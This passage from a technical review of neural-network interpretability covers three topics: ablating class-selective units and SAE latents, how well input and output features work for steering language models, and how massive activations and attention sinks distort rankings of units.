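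These experiments show that a unit can matter a lot for one class but very little for overall accuracy. It is less certain that selectivity identifies such units. Zhou and colleagues agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to the drop in overall accuracy when a unit is removed, but found that removing more selective units caused larger drops in the worst-affected class. They called selectivity a good predictor of that drop. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put this correlation at only about 0.22 and added that many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes. Although two of the three had worked on the original study and so had a position to defend, a correlation of 0.22 is weak.

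Selectivity seems to predict which class a unit affects better than it predicts the size of the effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class removing the unit would hurt most. The classifier was right for 38 per cent of units from networks not used in its training, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes.

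The averaging argument is also weaker for CIFAR-10, the dataset that gave Morcos and colleagues their most striking number. It has only ten classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points unless other classes improved, and a drop that large is easy to notice. Averaging over many classes can explain small overall effects on Places or ImageNet, but it doesn't explain why removing the more selective maps from the CIFAR-10 networks did less damage.

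### Removing the units for one class together

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the class-by-class test to groups of units in a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each class, they measured how accurately the network told that class from all the others on a balanced set of images, where guessing gives 50 per cent. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on training images, then removed the top units together and tested the network on new images.

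| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of that ability but ruined recognition of nearly every other class. When Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 units for each of the 365 classes in turn, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0 per cent.

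Bau and colleagues chose the units by their measured effect, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking by activation would have found them. It does suggest why class selectivity might miss some. A snow detector helps the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it is less class-selective than a unit active only for ski resorts. In this network, the units that best matched a recognisable concept were the ones that mattered to many classes. Someone looking for snow units should therefore measure selectivity for snow, and the accuracy lost on snowy scenes when a unit is removed.

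### Training networks with less selectivity

All of these studies remove units from a finished network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that such a test can't tell whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network developed on the assumption that they would be there. Redundant units can also hide each other's effects. They changed the training instead, adding a term to the loss:

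loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 networks for each value of α.

A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. When selectivity was penalized with α = −1, it fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with normal training, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, removing more than half of the selectivity had no effect on accuracy, and removing about 95 per cent lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even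 at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 the accuracy of the ResNet18 fell to about 25 per cent.

Training with the penalty could spread a selective response over several units, so that no single unit looks selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The highest value they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not simply spread the selectivity across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was about the same at every penalty. Those layers are close to the output, and the damage to single classes that Zhou and Bau reported also involved the last convolutional layer.

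The result shows that a network can classify images well with much less selectivity than it normally learns. A normally trained network may still rely on its selective units, because the penalised networks may have found another way to do the task. The ablation studies, despite their faults, are therefore more relevant for explaining an existing model. Leavitt and Morcos also report accuracy over all classes, the measure Zhou and colleagues objected to.

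In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined why networks learn selective units if they aren't needed. They followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the data) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

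They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network. A strong penalty from the start of training permanently reduced accuracy, but starting the same penalty at epoch 1 did little harm, and starting it at epoch 5 had almost no effect. Similarly, removing the most selective units in these parts did more damage early in training than later, although removing random units did more damage throughout. In the last part, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones.

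This weakens the argument that if a unit responds to dogs, it must be because later layers use the response. Later layers may have used it in the first epoch and then stopped, leaving what Ranadive and colleagues call a vestige. Training can therefore produce a response that is of little use to the finished network.

### Tests on narrower outputs

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos eventually proposed a test close to what their critics wanted. They suggested ablating units selective for a feature, such as curves, and measuring the damage on images that contain it. If the selective units are necessary, the damage should grow with their selectivity. They also suggested ablating directions that combine several units, to find out whether the network relies more on those.

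*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar experiment on GPT-2. It uses sentences like the one about John and Mary, and identifies SAE latents that are much more active when one name is the right answer. Ablating such a latent lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts with the latent's preferred name, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Over all prompts, removing the top five latents together reduced the lead only from 3.71 to 3.47 logits, and the model still answered 98.4 per cent correctly. As with the bed unit, most of the effect is not visible in the average. But even on prompts with its preferred name, each latent accounts for a fairly small part of the lead.

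*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applies the same idea to words with two meanings, such as "match". It measures perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as predictions get worse. Ablating neurons selective for one meaning raised GPT-2's perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating equal numbers of neurons that didn't distinguish the meanings changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively.

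Removing groups of neurons from larger models has a similar effect. Across six language models and 46 tasks, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons selective for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent, but reduced performance on tasks in other domains, such as arithmetic or physical reasoning, by less than 0.5 per cent. The damaged models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason.

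Adding up the effects of removing neurons one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing them as a group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* compares the effect of removing 100 neurons together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The two had opposite signs in 90 per cent of the groups tested.

The damage often spreads to related classes. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), ablating Llama 3.1 8B's C++ neurons reduced its performance on Java by 35.8 per cent. Ablating its Python neurons cut performance on JavaScript by 77.6 per cent, but the same test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a negligible effect. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) found a similar spread in an image model, where pruning neurons for fish also harmed recognition of reptiles and aquatic mammals. Measuring only the target class would have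 made these neurons look specific to it.

Removing a unit may also improve accuracy on some inputs, and an average can hide this too. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) ablated SAE latents in one layer of the image model CLIP. Overall accuracy rose only from 68.8 to 70.1 per cent, but accuracy on the group of images that the model had handled worst rose from 22.4 to 36.6 per cent. This was the best result from many combinations of layer and SAE, several of which changed nothing or made the worst group worse, so the gain is probably overstated.

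The choice of ranking still matters when researchers measure the right class. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 language models. With the two languages taken together, ablation hurt the targeted language more than the other in every model. But the effect for English alone was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them, and the apparent strength and direction of the separation between the languages depended on whether the researchers ranked neurons by activation magnitude or by gradient times activation.

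## Units that detect the input and units that change the output

A latent that is active on text about dogs can help a researcher identify such text, but raising its activation may not make the model write about dogs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the latents that detect a concept are usually different from those that make the model express it. They call a latent an input feature if it activates on particular tokens in the text, and an output feature if it makes the model produce particular tokens. If they are right, searching for latents by activation will mostly find input features, which are a poor choice for steering.

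### The logit lens and two scores

Arad and colleagues score latents with the help of the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of a model as though it had already reached the end. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to that vector, in this case a latent's decoder direction:

token scores = normalised decoder direction × unembedding

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if later layers did not change its contribution. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 as the latent's token list.

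To compute the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the latent is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = top tokens that are on the list / all top tokens

The input score measures more than detection. If a latent is active on every mention of the Eiffel Tower and promotes "Paris", it detects its concept perfectly, but its input score is zero if "Eiffel" isn't on the list of tokens it promotes.

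For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the highest activation of any latent there. They then find the list token that ranks highest in the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with steering − P without steering

The first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the probability of the best token on the list after steering. Unlike the gradient score in GradSAE, it doesn't require a correct answer as a target.

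Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which gave 2,600 and 4,200 latents. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. Those that did often steered the model towards words that commonly accompany the top tokens on their list. For example, a latent whose list begins with "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

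Two latents illustrate the difference. The researchers steered with each at several strengths and let the model continue "She saw a".

| | "Primary" latent | "Hair" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd with messy hair |
| Strong steering | Mostly "school", repeated | "hair", repeated |

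The "hair" latent never peaked on a token from its own list, so someone looking for hair among its top-activating tokens would have missed it. It still led the model to produce a fluent sentence about hair.

Arad and colleagues count the moderate result for the "primary" latent as no steering effect, which may be too strict. Under strong steering, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary". The mention of a teacher under moderate steering may have the same cause, though one sampled sentence is weak evidence. The output score can't measure this kind of effect because it counts only tokens on the latent's list.

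### Describing a latent by what it promotes

Most public descriptions of latents are based on top-activating examples, so they describe the inputs that activate the latent. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared these descriptions with those from two other methods. The first gives a language model the tokens at the top and bottom of the latent's logit-lens ranking and asks for a description. The second raises the latent's activation on 32 random prompts and bases the description on the tokens whose logits change most.

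The researchers tested how well each description predicted a latent's inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model read only the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the sentences meant to activate it. For outputs, they steered with the latent and with two random ones, and a judge model picked which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

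For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from top-activating examples passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the logit lens and 54.9 per cent for changes in logits. Descriptions from top-activating examples did better on the input test. For MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, they passed 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for the logit lens and 74 per cent for changes in logits. Descriptions that combined the methods generally did best on both tests. The 7-point difference on the output test is modest, and descriptions from top-activating examples still did well above chance, so they contain a fair amount of information about what a latent does.

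Sometimes a latent makes sense only when its input and output descriptions are read together. One latent was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions of 100 latents by hand, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41. For 23 the output description was more general, for another 23 the two combined into a fuller meaning, and for 13 they had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, which probably overstates the agreement.

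They also used output descriptions to search for inputs that would activate 1,850 latents listed as dead in a public database, meaning that they seemed never to activate. Prompts built from the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream latents and 9.1 per cent of the MLP ones. Most of these needed only a single token after the start-of-text marker. A recorded frequency of zero may therefore mean only that the dataset lacked text that activates the latent.

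### Filtering latents on AxBench

To test whether the output score helps with steering, Arad and colleagues first steered with each latent on 50 openings and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in the next 20 tokens. The count averaged 0.5 or 0.6 per text across all latents and between 1.1 and 1.4 among those with output scores above 0.9. Dropping latents at random instead made no real difference. But the output score and this count use the same token list, so we'd expect them to agree.

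A benchmark provides a more independent test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts per layer from existing descriptions of SAE latents and tested how well various methods could detect each concept or steer a model towards it. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it to include the concept. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

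score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, so an answer that only repeats "hair" scores zero. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and that SAE latents were not competitive at either steering or detection.

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, then dropped latents with low output scores. The table compares their results with those Wu and colleagues reported.

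| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in average internal states | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
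| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small added matrices, and LoReFT trains a small change to the model's internal states. With the strictest filter, SAE latents scored nearly as high as ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and higher at layer 31. Prompting the model to include the concept still scored about twice as high.

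In Arad and colleagues' experiment, filtering the latents raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered run. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered latents with the original result. The rest of that improvement came from repeating the experiment with different instructions and a different judge. These changes might also have raised the supervised methods' scores, but Arad and colleagues didn't rerun those methods under the new conditions.

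The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts. The filter removes a concept from the average if its latent has a low output score, while the supervised methods are scored on all 500. This is fine for someone who wants to know which latents are likely to work for steering, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards one of the removed concepts.

Better detection didn't produce better steering on AxBench. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by how well their activations separated examples with the concept from examples without it, the steering score went from 0.191 to 0.186 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.143 at layer 31.

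### Choosing by activation can still work

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had much more success with activations. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball". Their SAEs had 131,000 latents and came from layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They treated a latent as predicting a tag for a post if the fraction of the post's tokens on which it was active passed a threshold. They then looked for latents that passed this threshold on most posts with the tag and few posts without it. After removing rare tags, and latents with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

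On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When the researchers steered the model with one of them, a latent for alcohol, and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the output gave the correct answer followed by advice to drink responsibly. The judge scored it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.

Removing the output score from the selection lowered performance only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are poor predictors of which latents steer well.

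This may be partly because Jørgensen and Hansen chose their concepts and latents together. They could discard any tag without a good latent, much as the output filter discards concepts, and their tags are simpler than many AxBench descriptions. But simpler tags can't fully explain the result, because the latents they selected still steered better than random ones when they used the original public descriptions, even without the output score.

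The two groups also measured activation differently. The input score is based on the single token where a latent peaks, which favours latents for particular words. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how much of a post a latent is active on, which favours latents that stay active throughout a discussion of baseball. Such a latent is active where the model predicts the next word about baseball, so it seems more likely to influence that prediction. If so, how often a latent is active within a text may be a better guide to steering than its peak activation. The result may not carry over to other models, because the same method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

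Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined the more common practice of steering with many latents at once. They ranked latents by four activation-based scores, including differences in average activation and in frequency, then steered with the top k. The tasks were to change the sentiment of a text, make it less toxic, or settle a conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned. Success rose quickly with k at first, then levelled off or fell as more latents were added.

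They also kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked roughly 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 resulting sets beat the ordinary top 100. The best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that SAEs often split one concept among several latents, some of which rank low although their directions are similar. They therefore replaced part of each set with the nearest neighbours of its top latents, giving less weight to more distant neighbours. Success improved in all 24 combinations of score, task and model in their main comparison, usually by 1 or 2 points. The largest gain was on Llama 2 7B with latents chosen by average activation, where the share of non-toxic continuations rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent without steering. Ranking by activation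 alone had already produced 18 of those 22.5 points, so their description of it as "suboptimal" seems about right.

### Decoder geometry and ease of steering

Neighbouring latents also affect how strongly a latent must be steered to change the output. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected latents that might affect refusal. For each one, they found the smallest steering strength, from a fixed set of values up to 20, that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the latent's neighbour density, which is its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. Neighbour density can be computed from the SAE's weights without running the model.

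Latents in denser neighbourhoods tended to require less strength. The rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.546 for 73 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.288 at layer 20 of the 2B model, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was positive across all 113 latents (+0.275), but it disappeared when Khan and colleagues excluded the latents that never reached the threshold.

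The proposed mechanism is that steering one latent also moves the state along the decoder directions of its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one moves the state 2 units along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, this extra movement helps the model reach the threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of latents that were hard to steer. A latent's strong steering effect may therefore come partly from its neighbours.

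Most of these latents did not contribute to the model's ordinary refusals. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 59 of the 75 selected latents were never active on a reference set of 99 safety-related prompts. Yet steering with 73 of the 75 could raise refusals by 10 points, so at least 57 of the latents that were inactive on the reference prompts had an effect when steered. However, neither of the experiment's two controls steered with random directions, so some of these latents may have worked only because the change to the activations was large.

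Khan and colleagues also found that steering became harder near the end of the model. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 per cent of latents failed to reach the threshold, compared with 3 per cent at layer 20. Arad and colleagues, by contrast, found the highest output scores in late layers. The difference in tasks may explain this. A late latent can promote the word "hair" directly, but turning an answer into a refusal probably takes further processing, and few layers remain to do it.

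Researchers want to predict not only how easily a latent can be steered, but also how consistent its effect is across contexts and how much steering disturbs other latents. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that measures available before any intervention, such as decoder geometry and which latents tend to be active together, predict the latter two better than either frequency or activation magnitude alone.

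### How a detector can matter without promoting a word

Ablating a latent with a low output score can still have a large effect, because later units may use what the latent detects. In Anthropic's Kobe Bryant prompt, the Bryant latent had one of the largest effects, although the answer was "Sacramento". It could have that effect without making the model more likely to write "Bryant" after "In my experience,". A latent's effect may also vary with the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the related point that a latent can contribute coherently to the output without always pushing the logits in one direction.

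Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, traced some of these indirect effects through the weights. To find which tokens should activate a latent, they compared its encoder weights, which determine when it is active, with the model's embeddings of incoming tokens. They applied the logit lens to the latent's decoder direction to find which tokens it promotes. They counted a latent as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

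By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 promote a clear group of tokens. The share is higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, where Arad and colleagues found low scores of both types. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers promote a clear group of tokens, but over half do in the final layer. On the reading side, many latents are clear in the early layers, but almost none are after the first third of the model.

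The two models differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its unembedding, while Llama uses separate matrices. In Gemma, an early latent that responds to "primary" and writes something close to that word's embedding will seem to promote "primary" when viewed through the logit lens. In Llama, the logit lens would probably not show this connection, and the latent's input score would be low even if it detected the word reliably. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma, so the high input scores they found in early layers may not appear in models with separate matrices.

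Liu and Deng tested their weight-based predictions by ablating each latent on the prompts where it is most active. Removing a latent with a clear token meaning changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. The change was 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents, which had decoder directions of similar length but no clear meaning.

They then looked for latents that affect attention in the next layer by changing a token's query or key. They used the weights to identify latents important for queries, and ablating these changed the relevant attention weights by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparison latents. For keys the ratio was 9 to 37. The ratios are this large partly because the comparison latents have so little effect, and a change in attention needn't change the model's answer. But latents of this type can control which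 earlier words the model uses without promoting any word themselves, so an output score based on promoted tokens would miss them. In Gemma, most of the latents with the greatest influence on attention had no clear token meaning.

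## Very large activations that stand for no concept

The largest activations in many language models mainly affect attention and have no clear meaning. They take nearly the same value whatever the text is about, yet some models fail completely without them. A researcher who ranks units by magnitude will find these first, and they may matter a great deal for reasons unrelated to the concept under study.

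### Where massive activations occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream at one token position. An activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. For a short sentence, Llama 2 7B has around 40,000 activations at each layer, and at most four of them are massive.

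| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest magnitude | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The meaning of the first token in a text hardly affects whether it produces massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tried every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. At least 98 per cent of the items produced massive activations there, but rarely at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. One or two early blocks then add the huge values to the residual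 stream, where they stay until blocks near the end of the model add values of the opposite sign.

### The link to attention sinks

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 onwards, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them. Tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning are called attention sinks. The weights of an attention head must add up to 1, so the head has to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises one account in which the sink absorbs this surplus attention.

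Normalisation helps explain how a few huge numbers can produce a sink. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, with 2,600 in one, −1,500 in another and about 0.2 in the rest. Its length is about 3,000. Llama's normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √4,096, or 64. The two large values become about 55 and −32, and the others become about 0.004. If every coordinate were about 0.2, each would become about 1.

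The information in the other coordinates has almost disappeared, so the attention heads receive nearly the same vector from every token with massive activations. These tokens' keys and values barely change between prompts, and attending to one of them adds nearly the same vector each time.

The timing is consistent with this account. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. But a model can form sinks without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818 and, by their measure, 46 per cent of attention heads' possible sinks were present. With normalisation arranged differently, the largest activation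 was only 92, but the sink measure was still 42 per cent and perplexity was about the same (10.0 against 10.1). Turning off weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and worsened perplexity slightly, to 10.4. The largest activation therefore varied more than a hundredfold between models of similar quality.

Researchers still disagree about how massive activations and attention sinks are related. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* disputes that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two together prevent too much mixing between tokens.

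### Setting them to zero and to their mean

To test whether models need these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with means computed from 100 other sequences. They made the change at the layer where the values first appear and let the later layers run normally.

| Model and replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
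| Llama 2 7B, set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm.

When the massive activations are set to their means, they have the same values for every text, and the model works as before. Zeroing them must therefore do damage by removing a constant level that later layers rely on, not by removing information about the input. Massive activations seem to function like biases, which are a network's constant terms, much like unit a in the five-unit network.

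Massive activations vary a little. In Llama 2 7B, the largest one averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. That is only about 5.5 per cent of the average, but it is far larger than the median activation of 0.2, so it can distort contrast scores. If a researcher compared this unit's average activation at the first token over 100 texts about dogs with its average over 100 other texts, the two would typically differ by about 141 × √(2/100), or 20, by chance alone. That is a hundred times the median activation, so a plain difference in averages could still put this unit at the top of the list for dogs. Dividing by the standard deviation, as correlation does, prevents this.

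If massive activations serve as biases, a model with explicit biases shouldn't need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with explicit biases, in the form of an extra learned key and value in every attention head. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also got smaller activations in GPT-2 this way, though the model did worse on a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. The method failed in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra biases and 1,416 without them. Attention biases may therefore not fully explain massive activations in some architectures.

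Owen and colleagues also repeated the zero and mean tests on many more models. Their prompts began with the usual start-of-text marker, which the original prompts lacked.

| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
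| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

All five models have activations that meet the definition of massive, but zeroing them ruins Mistral's performance and barely affects Phi-4's. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models it would harm. So even an activation a thousand times the median may be unimportant by this test.

### How they distort causal rankings

Mean ablation deals with a massive activation when the unit is a coordinate of the residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that it works less well for SAE latents. An SAE has to reconstruct the huge values along with everything else, and it may spread them over many latents.

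Massive activations are nearly constant where they occur, but most tokens don't have them. Across all tokens, the residual stream therefore varies far more along one direction than along any other. This direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied.

Their standard SAEs keep the 64 highest-scoring latents for each token and have no penalty on the size of activations. Such an SAE can reconstruct PC1 with one latent that points along it, or with several latents that point partly elsewhere and cancel each other out. Suppose the stream has a value of 3,000 along PC1, and two latents have decoder directions 60 degrees to either side of it:

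first latent: 3,000 × (0.5 along PC1 + 0.87 sideways) = 1,500 along PC1 + 2,600 sideways

second latent: 3,000 × (0.5 along PC1 − 0.87 sideways) = 1,500 along PC1 − 2,600 sideways

Together the two latents give exactly 3,000 along PC1. If we ablate the second, the reconstruction has only half the correct value along PC1 and an error of 2,600 sideways, where the original value is zero. The loss may rise sharply even though neither latent represents a concept. To check that this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects and removed only their sideways parts. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and two of the Pythia models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole latents.

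Such groups can form PC1 in endless ways, so SAEs trained from different random starting weights build it differently. Delisle and Tan used this to detect the problem. They trained several SAEs on the same activations and counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in another SAE, regardless of how important the matching latent was. In GPT-2, 46.6 per cent of all active latents had a match, but only 5.5 per cent of the 50 most important ones did.

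Their remedy, called bypass, takes PC1 out of the SAE's job. If x is the activation vector after subtracting the average, and v is a vector of length one along PC1, then

input to the SAE = x − (x · v)v

final reconstruction = SAE output + (x · v)v + average

The language model still receives the PC1 signal that its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE no longer has to represent that signal. The table shows the percentage of top-50 latents that have a match in another SAE, before and after the bypass, for four measures of importance.

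| Measure | GPT-2 | Pythia 1.4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 5.5 → 73.0 | 6.0 → 92.0 | 39.5 → 94.5 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 87.0 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 94.5 |
| Mean ablation | 4.0 → 71.5 | 2.0 → 92.0 | 39.5 → 93.0 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 86.5 → 90.5 | 95.0 → 94.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 12.5 → 83.5 | 6.0 → 89.5 | 17.0 → 93.0 | 0.0 → 94.0 | 45.5 → 63.0 | 16.0 → 46.5 |
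| Integrated gradients | 7.0 → 82.0 | 10.0 → 90.5 | 11.0 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 96.0 | 34.0 → 86.5 | 31.0 → 88.0 |

Massive activations thus distort causal scores as well as magnitude. In the first four models, the top-ranked latents under all four measures mostly don't recur in another SAE. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for less of the variance, the gradient rankings had this problem but the ablation rankings did not. The integrated gradients figures before bypass for Qwen and Gemma 2 9B are less certain because some of the calculations didn't converge.

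Mean ablation probably fails here because these latents are active on few tokens. If a latent is 3,000 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, its mean is 30, so replacing 3,000 with the mean has almost the same effect as zeroing it. Drawing the replacement from the latent's other nonzero values works better in some models. It gave a match for 83 per cent of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 without bypass, but for only 27.5 per cent in Pythia 1.4B.

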